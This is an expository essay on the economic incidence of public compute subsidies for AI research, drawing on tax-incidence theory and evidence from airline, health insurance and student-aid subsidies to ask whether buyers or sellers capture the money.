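# Who Captures Public Subsidies for AI Research Compute

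## What compute subsidies are and what it means to capture one

A compute subsidy is public money that pays for some or all of the computing power, or compute, used to build, run or study AI systems. Governments have paid for scientists' computers since the late twentieth century, mainly for weather forecasting, climate research and national security. The newer schemes came with foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind today's chatbots, which take far more computing power to train than most universities have. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a study for the British research body the Ada Lovelace Institute, looked at such schemes in several countries and found that governments design and run them in very different ways.

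The stated beneficiaries are usually researchers, but they rarely keep the money. A group with a voucher spends it at a cloud company, which has bought its chips from a chip maker. If prices rise at either step, part of the benefit goes to companies that never applied for the subsidy. Here, capturing a subsidy means ending up better off because of it, whether or not you were the named recipient.

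### What a research group buys, and from whom

Compute subsidies mainly buy time on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first designed for video games that also suit the arithmetic of AI. This time is usually measured in GPU-hours, each being one hour's use of one chip. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that reserving a machine with eight of Nvidia's A100 chips on Amazon's cloud for five years cost about $650,000. That works out to 350,400 GPU-hours at roughly $1.86 each. The paper estimates that four such chips could train Pythia-1B, a small language model, in 18 days, which is 1,728 GPU-hours, or about $3,200 at that rate. The A100 is now an old chip, so these figures give only a sense of scale.

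A cloud bill also includes charges for storage, networking, and often egress, which means moving data out of the company's cloud. Some groups pay to send queries to a closed commercial model instead of renting chips. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), the report of a workshop for the US National Science Foundation (NSF), notes that these researchers never get the model itself, which limits what they can study.

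The chain of sellers starts with the chip maker, usually Nvidia. Next come the companies that put chips into data centres and rent them out. The largest are the hyperscalers, general cloud companies that also sell storage, databases and other services. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud dominate the market outside China, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). Specialist GPU clouds are smaller and mainly rent out AI chips. One of them, Voltage Park, announced a gift of one million GPU-hours to an American public scheme in *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources*. Resellers own few or no chips. They buy capacity from a cloud and sell it on, perhaps with technical help or simpler billing.

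This chain is concentrated near the top. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, four or five customers have brought in about half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in recent years, and hyperscalers pay less for their chips than the average customer does. Epoch AI also estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. That share includes compute that isn't for rent, since these companies use much of it to train and run their own models. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* attributes about three quarters of Google's compute to chips Google designed itself, which sets it apart from the other four. A subsidy dollar spent at Google may therefore send less to Nvidia than one spent at Microsoft.

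Public schemes are intended for university groups, nonprofits, startups and safety researchers, most of whom are small customers. Safety researchers study how AI systems fail or could do harm, and may work at any of the other three. When Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions in April 2024, the typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no cloud budget. The sample was small and recruited through social media and word of mouth, and most respondents were PhD students. Startups are in a different position because sellers seek their business. The Decoder's news report *OpenAI and Anthropic are giving away millions in computing power* describes private credits worth $500,000 for each company in the startup programme Y Combinator.

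### Four forms of public support

A compute voucher is public money that a user may spend only on computing, usually with a choice of approved suppliers. Under a cost-share subsidy, the state pays a fixed percentage of the user's computing bill and the user pays the rest. Officials use these terms loosely. For example, the "computing power vouchers" in Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai to expand AI application by subsidizing computing power, LLMs, and more* (2025) are a cost share, since they cover up to 30% of what an organisation pays to rent AI computing.

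A cloud credit is a balance that the holder can spend with only one cloud company. Either a funder buys the credit or the company donates it. The other form of subsidy is time on a public machine. The state or a university owns the computer, and researchers apply for hours on it.

Vouchers and credits are quick to set up. Sastry and colleagues observe that credits at existing cloud providers require no new institution and use expertise the companies already have, but risk strengthening the largest providers. Davies and Vipra also warn that such schemes may just subsidise incumbents. Public ownership removes the cloud company's margin but not the chip maker's. Some of Davies and Vipra's interviewees thought that governments weaken their bargaining position when they seek to buy AI hardware specifically, because so few companies can supply it.

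### Why governments pay

The usual argument for compute subsidies starts from the gap between industry and academia. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined 650 notable AI models and classed as large those in the top quarter for computing used among models of their time. Academic labs built around 65% of these large models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. The private sector's share of AI supercomputing power rose from under 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60% to 15%, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Industry produced nearly 90% of notable models in 2024, and more than 90% in 2025 according to the United Nations University. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a count that found no notable models from academia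 in 2024.

These counts cover only notable or unusually large models, where the gap ought to be widest. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 6,517 papers for *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*. They found that computing resources correlated with citations and national funding, but not strongly with whether the work came from academia or industry. The gap may therefore be smaller in ordinary published research than at the frontier. But a sample of published papers cannot include projects that groups dropped because they lacked chips.

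Money also explains only part of the gap. Besiroglu and colleagues list engineering skill among its causes, since large clusters need dedicated staff, whom academic groups seldom have. A voucher for GPU-hours does not cover their salaries.

Governments have other aims too. Davies and Vipra list national competitiveness, less dependence on foreign suppliers, and research that companies neglect because it is unprofitable. Besiroglu and colleagues want public compute to favour this neglected research, particularly work on the safety, security and inner workings of large models. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, says the American pilot scheme is meant particularly for research on safe, secure and trustworthy AI.

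What counts as a leak depends on which of these aims a government has. If a city wants more data centres, higher profit margins for local cloud companies are part of the plan. Shanghai's announcement, for example, lists stronger computing platforms among the purposes of its vouchers. But if the aim is to support independent safety research, the subsidy money that goes to those margins is lost to that research.

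### Incidence, seller's share and buyer's share

Economists use "incidence" to mean who a tax or subsidy makes better or worse off, and by how much, once prices have adjusted. The study of tax incidence begins with the insight that the person legally required to pay a tax may not be the person it makes worse off (Fullerton and Metcalf, 2002). A subsidy is a tax with the sign reversed, so the person who receives it may not be the one who gains.

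The person who claims a subsidy may not be the one who gains from it. If a carmaker cannot build any more hybrids this year and customers are already queuing, it could raise the price by the full amount of a buyer's tax credit and still sell every car, leaving the buyer no better off. Sallee (2011), in *The Surprising Incidence of Tax Credits for the Toyota Prius*, checked this against sales records and found that buyers kept the whole credit even though Toyota was short of cars. Sallee's explanation is that customers have to search for a car, which ties prices at one time to prices at another, and that it then matters who formally receives the money, contrary to the textbook rule. Benzarti reviews mounting evidence against that rule.

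Chip scarcity gives sellers an opportunity to capture compute subsidies, but whether they do has to be measured. Buyers captured the tax credits for the Toyota Prius even though the car was in short supply.

In an invented example, a GPU-hour costs $2.00 and the government starts paying $1.00 of it. If the price stays at $2.00, the researcher pays $1.00 and gains the entire subsidy. If the cloud company raises its price to $2.40, the researcher pays $1.40. The seller's share, the part of each subsidy dollar that goes to sellers through higher prices, is 40%. The buyer's share, the part that lowers what the subsidised buyer pays or improves what the buyer gets, is 60%. In standard theory, the split depends on how strongly buyers and sellers respond to price.

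That calculation omits two effects. If the cloud company bids for more chips, some of its 40 cents goes to the chip maker, much as farm subsidies can raise landlords' rents and the incomes of seed and fertiliser suppliers in an example from the Minneapolis Fed. Researchers outside the scheme also now pay $2.40 an hour, which leaves them 40 cents an hour worse off with no subsidy to offset it.

Many studies use the term "pass-through" for one of these shares, but some mean the buyer's share and others the seller's. Cabral, Geruso and Mahoney (2018), in *Do Larger Health Insurance Subsidies Benefit Patients or Producers?*, report that American insurers pass through 45% of extra government payments in lower premiums and another 9% in better benefits, so the buyer's share is 54%. Lucca, Nadauld and Shen (2019), in *Credit Supply and the Rise in College Tuition*, report a pass-through of about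 60 cents on the dollar from higher limits on subsidised student loans into tuition. There the term refers to money flowing to the seller, so a high pass-through is bad for students. The 60 cents is also measured per dollar of lending, which is not quite the same as per dollar of subsidy.

### How a subsidy can miss

Higher prices are the route that incidence studies usually measure. A subsidy can also miss its target while prices stand still.

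Additionality is the part of subsidised computing that would not have happened without the subsidy. It is separate from the buyer's share. If a well-funded lab uses a voucher to rent GPUs it would otherwise have paid for itself, and prices do not change, the buyer's share is 100% but no extra research gets done. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*, on the American pilot, states that for many teams access enabled work that would otherwise have been "difficult or impossible to conduct". That may well be right, but it is a funder's account of its own programme, and measuring additionality would require following similar teams that applied and got nothing.

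A seller can also capture a subsidy through later purchases. A customer is locked in when leaving a supplier costs more than the gain from a better offer elsewhere. Someone who uses free credits to build a project, storing data in one cloud and writing code for its particular services, may go on paying that company for years. The terms of a credit can encourage this. Stanford HAI's *Google Cloud Credit Grants*, a university programme, gives preference to proposals that make distinctive use of Google's cloud over other computing infrastructure. The researcher gains at first, and the seller gains later from full-price purchases, which a study of prices during the scheme would miss.

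Finally, the hours may go to people other than those the scheme set out to reach. Allen and Taufer report that from 2014 to 2023, researchers at R1 universities, the most research-intensive in the United States, made up about 71% of users of shared national computing resources and used roughly three quarters of the computing time. Davies and Vipra found the same risk elsewhere, that schemes keep serving people who already know how to apply. They use "value capture" for a broader worry, which includes companies taking research done on public machines and selling the results.

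For compute itself, there is little evidence on most of this and almost none on prices, and what exists is theoretical. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a developer that charges a company for using its AI model. Without a subsidy, the developer may keep its fee low so that the customer gains experience with the AI model and stays. A subsidy increases usage and gives the developer more reason to charge a high fee. Under some conditions, the developer raises its fee by more than the subsidy, so the seller's share of the subsidy exceeds 100%, though all parties gain under other conditions. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2026) finds that compute subsidies help consumers only when computing and data preparation costs are already low. Both papers use game theory, with no prices from an actual scheme, and study companies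 that sell AI products rather than university groups that rent GPUs.

No published study seems to have measured the seller's share of a compute subsidy. Economists have measured that share for student aid, housing and health insurance, where they could track how prices moved when subsidies changed, so those markets are the place to start.

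## How a subsidy is divided between buyers and sellers

A subsidy lets buyers pay less, so they want to buy more. If sellers can easily produce more, the price hardly rises and buyers keep nearly all of the subsidy. If sellers can't, the price rises until demand matches supply, and most of the subsidy goes to sellers.

The supply elasticity, e_S, is the percentage by which sellers increase the quantity they supply when the price rises by one per cent. The demand elasticity, e_D, is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases after the same price rise, written here as a positive number.

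### When every buyer gets the subsidy

Start with a market in which no buyer or seller is big enough to influence the price. The state introduces a small subsidy, ds, on every unit sold, and the market price p rises by some amount dp. Sellers now receive dp more per unit, so the quantity they offer grows by the proportion e_S × dp/p. Buyers pay ds − dp less, so the quantity they want grows by e_D × (ds − dp)/p. The two increases have to match:

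e_S × dp = e_D × (ds − dp)

Solving for the price rise per dollar of subsidy gives the seller's share:

dp/ds = e_D / (e_S + e_D)

The buyer's share is the rest, e_S / (e_S + e_D). With e_D = 1 and e_S = 0.25, sellers get 80 cents of each dollar. If supply were much more responsive, with e_S = 4, they would get 20 cents. Weyl and Fabinger (2012) derive the same split for taxes in *Pass-through as an Economic Tool*. The side that responds less to price bears more of a tax and gets more of the benefit of a subsidy.

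In this theory, it makes no difference whether the state gives the subsidy to buyers or sellers. Weyl and Fabinger trace this principle to Jenkin's work in 1871–72 and extend it to monopolies. The Prius tax credit seems to be an exception. The formula is exact only for small subsidies. For a large one, such as half the bill, Weyl and Fabinger average the split over each small increase from zero to the full subsidy, weighting each increase by the quantity sold.

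### When only a few buyers get it

Most buyers of GPU time get no help from a public scheme. Let f be the fraction of demand that the state subsidises, and suppose that recipients respond to prices like everyone else. Only recipients get the subsidy, but all buyers face the higher market price, so

dp/ds = f × e_D / (e_S + e_D)

If f is 0.001 and the elasticities are as before, a subsidy of one dollar per subsidised unit raises the market price by 0.08 cents. Sellers still gain 80 cents per subsidy dollar, because they collect the rise on every unit they sell, which is a thousand times as many units as the state subsidises.

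An example with invented quantities shows the same thing. Sellers supply one million GPU-hours a day at $2.00 each. The state pays 10 cents an hour towards 1,000 of those hours, or $100 in total. Recipients now pay 5% less, so they want about 50 more hours. The market price has to rise by 0.004%, or $0.00008 an hour, to free up those hours. At the new price, sellers supply 10 more hours and unsubsidised customers buy 40 fewer.

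That tiny price rise, over a million hours, brings sellers an extra $80. Recipients pay 8 cents of it and end up $99.92 better off, while unsubsidised buyers pay the other $79.92. The gains to sellers and recipients, minus the loss to unsubsidised buyers, equal the $100 that the state spent.

So a study of what recipients pay would correctly put the buyer's share at nearly 100%. Buyers outside the scheme pay the sellers' 80 cents. A government should perhaps not mind much if those buyers are large AI companies, but if they are academics who applied to the scheme and got nothing, the scheme is harming people it was meant to help.

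Sellers capture part of a subsidy only if it leads recipients to buy more than they otherwise would. If the subsidised groups would have rented the same 1,000 hours anyway, demand and the price don't change, and the groups have an extra $100 to spend on something else. This is a problem for anyone designing a scheme, because subsidies that get recipients to use more compute also tend to raise its price, which passes some of the money to sellers.

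When f is very small, sellers gain roughly e_R / (e_S + e_D) per subsidy dollar, where e_R is the recipients' own demand elasticity, so they gain more when recipients respond more strongly to price. Groups with very small budgets may respond to a discount much more strongly than companies do. If e_R is 3, sellers gain $2.40 for every dollar the state spends, again almost entirely from other buyers.

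Many compute vouchers are closer to a case in which the state pays the full price for groups that would otherwise have rented nothing. If vouchers buy 1,000 hours a day in the same invented market, the state spends about $2,000, and all 1,000 hours are new demand. The price rises by about 0.08%, so sellers supply 200 more hours and other buyers rent 800 fewer. Sellers gain about $1,600 from the higher price, which is again 80 cents per subsidy dollar, although the formula is now 1 / (e_S + e_D).

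Further assumptions are that GPU-hours are interchangeable, that everyone pays the same price, and that this price is free to move. If a cloud company holds its list price steady while its machines are full, the extra demand creates a queue instead of raising the price, and other customers bear the burden by waiting.

In the extreme case, every data centre is full and nobody can get more chips, so e_S is zero. A subsidy for all buyers then raises the price by its full amount, and the seller's share is 100% however buyers respond. A subsidy for only a few buyers still helps them, but every extra hour they use is an hour that someone else loses. Such a subsidy may still be worth paying for if the government thinks the research matters more than the work it displaces.

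### Sellers with market power

A company that can set its own price limits output to keep the price up. Weyl and Fabinger show that a monopolist bears all of a small tax, and that buyers bear a further burden. A small subsidy works the same way in reverse, so the monopolist gains about a dollar for each dollar of subsidy, and buyers gain as well.

The monopolist gains the full dollar because it could raise its posted price by a dollar and keep the entire subsidy. After the subsidy, buyers would pay what they paid before and buy as much as before. Another price may be more profitable still, but for a small subsidy the difference is negligible, because the monopolist had already picked its most profitable price and small moves away from it barely affect profit. The total gain exceeds what the state spends because output was too low to begin with, and each extra unit is worth more to its buyer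 than it costs to make.

How much buyers gain depends on the shape of demand. If demand is a straight line and each unit costs the same to produce, the posted price rises by 50 cents and buyers gain 50 cents. If instead the demand elasticity is 2 at every price, the posted price falls by a dollar and buyers gain two dollars. The monopolist gains a dollar in both cases.

Weyl and Fabinger use a conduct parameter, θ, for markets between perfect competition (θ = 0) and monopoly (θ = 1). If b is the buyer's share, sellers gain 1 − (1 − θ) × b per subsidy dollar. θ is one quarter when four equal companies compete by choosing how much to supply. The table applies these formulas to a subsidy of $1 per unit for every buyer. Its last two rows assume straight-line demand and a constant cost per unit.

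| Market | Rise in posted price | Buyers' gain | Sellers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive, unlimited supply at constant cost | $0.00 | $1.00 | $0.00 |
| Competitive, e_D = 1 and e_S = 0.25 | $0.80 | $0.20 | $0.80 |
| Competitive, fixed capacity | $1.00 | $0.00 | $1.00 |
| Four equal sellers | $0.20 | $0.80 | $0.40 |
| Monopoly | $0.50 | $0.50 | $1.00 |

In the competitive rows, the sellers' gain equals the price rise. With market power it is larger, so a study that looks only at prices will understate what sellers got. (A later correction by Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2021), in *Pass-Through as an Economic Tool*, concerns the earlier paper's formulas for added competition and price discrimination, which play no part in these results.)

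Market power affects how a subsidy is divided even when the scheme is too small to change prices. Suppose a cloud company has idle machines and charges $2.00 for a GPU-hour that costs it $1.20 to provide. A voucher that brings in a new customer earns the company 80 cents of profit per hour, or 40 cents per subsidy dollar. If the machines were already full, the new customer would only displace another, and the company would earn no extra profit.

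### When the seller knows who has a subsidy

A small f protects recipients only as long as they pay the same price as everyone else. If a seller can charge them a different price, they become a separate market in which f is 1. A monopolist facing straight-line demand then raises the recipients' posted price by 50 cents per subsidy dollar, compared with 0.05 cents when one buyer in a thousand is subsidized and all buyers pay the same price.

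A seller can charge subsidy recipients more than other customers only if it can identify the recipients, rivals are unable or unwilling to undercut it, and other customers cannot buy at the ordinary price and resell to recipients. When a scheme pays suppliers directly, they learn who the recipients are. Competition would normally still protect recipients, but a customer whose data and code are locked in to one cloud may not have a practical alternative.

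Air fares illustrate the opposite problem, in which a seller with market power charges everyone the same price. Spain pays 75% of the fare for residents of the Canary Islands, the Balearic Islands, Ceuta and Melilla. Alonso and Socorro, in *Blind tickets to solve the inefficiencies of subsidies for residents*, model a monopoly airline whose resident passengers are willing to pay more than other passengers to fly to the same place.

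In a made-up example, residents make up 30% of travellers and will pay up to €100 for the flight, while everyone else will pay up to €60. Serving a passenger costs the airline nothing extra. Without a subsidy, the airline earns most by charging €60 and filling the plane. With the 75% discount, residents will accept a posted fare of €400, since they pay only €100 of it. The airline earns twice as much from 30 residents at €400 as from 100 passengers at €60, so it charges €400. The other passengers stop flying, and residents pay €40 more than they did without the subsidy.

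Real demand is less clear-cut because people within each group differ. But *Air transport subsidies for resident passengers when carriers have market power* (Valido, Socorro and colleagues, 2014) also finds that unsubsidised passengers may drop out of the market if the share of residents is high enough. The evidence on Spanish fares is mixed. Alonso and Socorro cite one study that found no price difference when the discount rose from 50% to 75%, and another, by Spain's fiscal watchdog AIReF, that found higher fares for non-residents, especially on routes with more residents.

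The proposed remedy is for the airline to sell cheap "blind" tickets, whose buyers learn the destination only after paying. Residents who need to get home mostly want an ordinary ticket, so the airline can bring back other travellers with a smaller cut to its main fare. In the model, residents may also get a further discount. Separate prices can therefore help the people a subsidy would otherwise price out, and they don't always hurt recipients.

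The mix of customers also affects how health insurance subsidies are divided. Polyakova and Ryan show in *Subsidy Targeting with Market Power* that when sellers have market power, targeting subsidies by a visible trait such as income can distort who benefits. They estimate that less than half of the American premium subsidy they studied reaches consumers.

### How the design changes the user's interest in a low price

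A useful way to compare subsidy designs is to ask how much of an extra dollar on the price the user has to pay.

When a subsidy is a fixed sum per unit, the user pays all of any price increase. Jaffe and Shepard (2020), in *Price-Linked Subsidies and Imperfect Competition in Health Insurance*, point out that such a subsidy shifts the demand curve without changing its slope. Buyers want more at each price, but sellers who charge a dollar more lose as many customers as they would have without the subsidy.

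When the state pays half the bill, the user pays only 50 cents of each extra dollar the seller charges. Kiso (2021), in *A Subsidy That Is Inversely Related to the Product Price*, works out what this costs when sellers have market power. Suppose a GPU-hour costs $1.20 to provide and a 50% subsidy leads to a posted price of $2.00. The user and the state each pay $1.00, and the seller makes 80 cents. A fixed subsidy of 60 cents would give the user the same $1.00 price, with a posted price of $1.60 and a profit of 40 cents. The percentage subsidy costs the state 40 cents more, all of which goes to the seller.

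*Subsidies in air transport markets* (Rus Mendoza and Socorro Quevedo, 2022) likewise concludes that a fixed discount is always better than a percentage one. Valido and colleagues disagree that it is always better, because in their model the better choice depends on how much residents are willing to pay. The choice matters little in a competitive market, where sellers can't raise prices just because customers are indifferent to them.

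Kiso prefers a subsidy that shrinks as the price rises, so that each dollar the seller adds to the price raises the user's payment by more than a dollar. In the same example, the state could pay one third of the gap between the posted price and $3.00. The seller would then post $1.50, the state would pay 50 cents, and the user would again pay $1.00.

Japan similarly tied its subsidy for home solar panels to their price. In 2012, households got ¥35,000 per kilowatt if the system cost no more than ¥475,000 per kilowatt, ¥30,000 if it cost up to ¥550,000, and nothing above that. Prices bunched just below both thresholds. Kiso infers that sellers cut prices to qualify, which seems likely, though we can't tell from the bunching what each seller would otherwise have charged.

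There are two obstacles to copying this design for compute. First, better chips are worth more, so the threshold has to vary with quality and someone has to keep updating it. Second, Kiso assumes that every purchase of the product qualifies for the subsidy. A cloud company with one subsidised customer in a thousand won't change its list price to suit the scheme, so the design will matter mainly where there are many recipients or they negotiate their own prices.

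Some governments instead tie the subsidy to market prices. In the Massachusetts insurance scheme that Jaffe and Shepard study, the state set the subsidy so that the cheapest plan always cost the customer a fixed, affordable amount. If the insurer with the cheapest plan charged a dollar more, the subsidy on every plan went up by a dollar. Customers could still switch to a rival, whose plan now cost them a dollar less if its price hadn't changed. But the increase wouldn't drive people to go without insurance, so the insurer could charge a bigger markup.

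The equivalent for compute would be a voucher that covers the going rate for a GPU-hour minus a fixed contribution from the researcher. This would protect researchers from price increases, whereas a voucher worth a fixed number of dollars buys half as many hours if prices double. Jaffe and Shepard find that this kind of protection can justify linking subsidies to prices, but in their simulations it does so only if the regulator's forecast of costs is off by more than 12.5%.

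A subsidy that covers the full price up to a cap is harder to classify, because its effect depends on whether the user reaches the cap. A group with $10,000 for GPU time and a project that could use 10,000 hours will look hard for a good price, since $2.00 an hour buys 5,000 hours and $4.00 buys only 2,500. If the project needs only 1,000 hours, the group has no financial reason to prefer $2.00 to $10.00, unless it can keep what it doesn't spend. If the cap is in hours instead of dollars, the group has no reason to care about price with either project. A ceiling on the hourly rate limits what sellers can charge, but it also gives them a price to aim for.

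A cap can also change the effect of a cost-share subsidy. A company whose bill is far above the cap receives the same amount whether or not it rents another hour, so it pays the full price of that hour. This gives it a strong reason to bargain over the price, but the subsidy gives it little reason to use more compute.

### Subsidies that pass through an AI company

In all these examples, the subsidised buyer is also the final user. Qian and colleagues study a longer chain, in which one provider owns an AI model and two competing firms fine-tune it, or train it further on specialised data, for their own products. Their example is legal assistants built on OpenAI's models. Each firm pays the provider once to fine-tune the model and again each time a customer uses it.

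The provider sets both prices first. The firms then choose how much data to use, and finally set prices for their own customers. More data makes a better product, but the costs of computing and of preparing the data both rise with the square of the amount, so doubling the data quadruples them. The state pays a fixed percentage of the provider's computing cost for fine-tuning.

The subsidy leads the provider to charge less for fine-tuning. The two firms that buy it use more data, their products improve, and consumers are better off. The provider's profit always rises, partly because better products attract more use, and it may charge more for that use. The firms can end up worse off if computing is expensive enough that the saving on fine-tuning doesn't cover their extra data costs and usage fees, so a lower fine-tuning price doesn't show that they captured the subsidy. When computing is cheaper,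 everyone gains.

Consumers gain in every version of the model, but their gain exceeds the cost to the state only when computing and data preparation are cheap and the subsidy rate is not too high. Past a certain point, the state pays for additional fine-tuning that consumers value less and less. Qian and colleagues expect subsidies to become more worthwhile as computing gets cheaper.

That test leaves out the provider's and firms' profits, so a subsidy can fail it and still produce gains larger than its cost once those are counted. The test doesn't set a specific price, because "low" is relative to the strength of demand and competition in the model, and nobody has yet estimated where a real market falls. The model is also narrow, with a single provider, two identical firms, linear demand, and a subsidy that covers all the fine-tuning.

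The test also does not suit university research, which has no customers whose purchases reflect its value. But as with these commercial products, a seller of several services can probably cut the price of one and earn the money back on another.

### What to look for in the evidence

To work out who gained from a real scheme, one would first need to know how much extra computing recipients did because of it. One would then need f, the share of the market that the scheme pays for, which depends heavily on how the market is defined. The same scheme might pay for a thousandth of the world's GPU rental and a third of the business of the few local companies on its approved list.

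The elasticities of supply and demand also matter, as does the period they cover, because a company that can't add chips this month may be able to build a data centre in two years. If sellers have market power, it also helps to know their margin on an extra hour of compute, and what recipients pay compared with similar customers who have no subsidy. The contract terms should show how much of a price rise the user has to pay, and whether the seller can recover a discount through other charges.

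Price data alone will rarely show how a small subsidy is divided. In the invented market above, even the vouchers that paid the whole bill raised the price by only 0.08%, too little to distinguish from normal changes in GPU prices. A study could therefore find no price rise even if sellers were gaining 80 cents of each subsidy dollar. The effect is much easier to see where subsidised customers make up a large part of a seller's business, as at colleges where most students receive aid.

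## Evidence from higher education: student aid and tuition

In 1987 William Bennett, then the US education secretary, argued in the *New York Times* that increases in federal student aid had let colleges raise tuition, because federal loans would cushion the rise for students. Economists call this the Bennett hypothesis. NPR's *Will the new student loan limits actually drive down tuition?* (2026) reports that it is now part of the official case for new limits on student loans. In the passage that Kelchen, a higher education finance researcher, quotes in *New Evidence on the Bennett Hypothesis and Federal Student Aid*, Bennett denied that aid causes tuition to rise and said only that it helps make the rises possible.

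Colleges are a useful case because they know a lot about their customers. American students who want federal aid fill in a form about their family's income and assets. The government sends this information to every college the student lists, along with an estimate of what the family can pay. Each college works out which government grants the student will get before deciding on its own discount. The student sees only the final offer and can't tell what the discount would have been without the grant. Few students compare offers. In *The Road to Pell is Paved with Good Intentions*, Lesley Turner (2014) found that only 28% of new students close to the income cutoff for the main federal grant listed more than one college.

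A college can capture aid by raising tuition for everyone or by giving smaller discounts to students with aid. Raising tuition deters students without aid, so it is most profitable where most students receive aid. In 2012, about 66% of students at for-profit colleges received the main federal grant, compared with 31% at public colleges and 25% at private nonprofit ones. A state legislature or board sets tuition at many public colleges, so those colleges can't raise it themselves.

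### Raising tuition

For-profit colleges mostly teach trades such as hairdressing, and some get up to 90% of their revenue from federal aid. About half of all for-profit colleges do not participate in the aid programmes, so official statistics miss them. Cellini and Goldin (2012), in *Does Federal Student Aid Raise Tuition?*, used records from five states to identify these colleges and compared tuition for similar courses. Colleges whose students could get aid charged about 78% more than the others, a difference about equal to the value of the aid.

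Cellini and Goldin ran two checks on whether better teaching might explain the higher price at aid-eligible colleges. In hairdressing and beauty courses, the price gap remained after they adjusted for each school's pass rate in licensing exams. They also compared prices for courses that were too short to qualify for aid. Eligible colleges charged almost the same as ineligible colleges for these courses, but far more for courses long enough to qualify.

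The tuition gap between eligible and ineligible colleges doesn't show how much of the aid colleges capture. Suppose all colleges charged $5,000 before the government introduced $4,000 in aid. Eligible colleges might then raise tuition to $9,000 while the others stayed at $5,000, so that eligible colleges captured all the aid. Or eligible colleges might expand and charge $7,000, while competition pushed the others down to $3,000. Students at both would then pay $2,000 less than before, after aid, but the gap would still be $4,000. Cellini and Goldin leave open who ultimately benefits from the aid, and note that some of the extra tuition may pay for recruitment and student services.

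Studies that track prices as aid changes give better evidence. Lucca, Nadauld and Shen based their 60-cent estimate on increases in the amount that undergraduates could borrow from the federal government. A higher limit matters most at colleges where many students already borrow the maximum, and tuition rose more at those colleges. The estimate is for subsidised loans, on which the government pays the interest while the student is in college. Tuition rose only about 20 cents per extra dollar of unsubsidised loans.

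Kelchen discusses an early version of this work, in which the effects were largest at the most expensive private nonprofit colleges. Shares in for-profit college companies also rose a total of about 10% more than expected around the passage of three laws that expanded aid, so investors seem to have thought these companies would benefit. But the researchers measured posted tuition, not what students paid after discounts, and couldn't see whether students took out fewer private loans.

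*PLUS or Minus?* (Black, Turner and Denning, 2023) uses records for individual graduate students in Texas, which show the discounts they received. Before July 2006, most American graduate students could borrow up to $18,500 a year from the federal government. A new programme, Grad PLUS, then let them borrow up to the full cost of attendance (tuition, books and living expenses). Since universities set most of that cost, the programme in effect let them set the limit on their students' loans.

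List prices rose more in programmes where many students had been borrowing the old maximum. For each extra dollar of federal loans per student, the list price rose by about a dollar. Universities gave back roughly a third of this in grants, so the price students paid rose by 64 cents.

Students got little for the extra money. Enrolment in expensive programmes didn't grow once loans covered the full price, as it should have if lack of credit had been keeping people out. Black and colleagues can rule out growth of more than about 1% for each extra $1,000 of borrowing. The share of Black and Hispanic students didn't rise either. *How did Expanded Access to Federal Student Loans Influence Graduate Student Borrowing?* (Black and Denning, 2023) reports that students who had been at the old limit took out $6,159 more in federal loans but $2,578 less in private ones, and were no more likely to graduate.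 A good part of the federal money thus replaced loans students could already get, which is a failure of additionality as well as a sign of capture.

The Texas price data show the total cost of attendance, not tuition alone. This flaw is probably minor, because universities usually set one living allowance for all students, so differences between programmes come mainly from tuition. A bigger assumption is that prices in heavily and lightly affected programmes would have risen in parallel without Grad PLUS. The study also excludes for-profit colleges.

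Kelchen also studied Grad PLUS, in law, business and medical schools, and found no clear effect on prices. Kelchen looked for a break in tuition growth after 2006, but Black and colleagues point out that the Great Recession came soon afterwards and could have hidden one. Kelchen also compared graduate tuition with undergraduate tuition, but undergraduate loan limits rose twice in the same period. If this raised undergraduate tuition, the comparison would understate the effect of Grad PLUS. Medical students are a weak test in any case, because they could already borrow $20,000 a year more than most graduate students.

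Kelchen told NPR that the Bennett hypothesis makes sense for programmes that are "massive profit centers", and that medical schools lose money. But a school that loses money on each student also has reason to charge more when its students can borrow more. The Texas study is the more convincing of the two because it compares programmes that went through the same recession. It can't show that law or medical schools across the country behaved the same way, though.

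### Cutting discounts

Lesley Turner and Nicholas Turner separately studied whether colleges instead give smaller discounts to students with aid, and they got very different answers.

Lesley Turner studied Pell Grants, the main federal grant for students from low-income families, using a sample of about 152,500 undergraduates. The grant shrinks by a dollar for every extra dollar the government expects the family to contribute. The smallest grant is $400, and families just past the cutoff get nothing.

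That sudden drop lets Turner compare students whose families are almost equally well off, some of whom get $400 while others don't. Colleges gave the grant holders bigger discounts, by nearly 40 cents per grant dollar, so on this evidence the seller's share is negative. But Turner also looked at the slope and found that discounts shrank by 17 cents for each extra grant dollar. On this evidence, colleges capture 17% of the money.

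In Turner's explanation, a Pell Grant both provides money and labels a student as a Pell recipient. Colleges want to enroll some recipients, so they add an average of $284 to those students' discounts. They then cut the discount by 17 cents for every grant dollar. On those averages, the cut exceeds the $284 once a grant passes about $1,670, and only a fifth of recipients receive a larger discount overall. Colleges capture 12% of all Pell money, revised down from 16% in Turner's earlier draft, *The Incidence of Student Financial Aid* (2012).

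The share of aid that colleges capture varies widely by type of college. Public colleges capture less than 5%, while the more selective private nonprofits capture over two thirds. For-profit colleges capture only 6% through smaller discounts. This 6% is compatible with the 78% gap in tuition, because Turner compares students at the same college in the same year and so can't detect a price rise that all of them pay.

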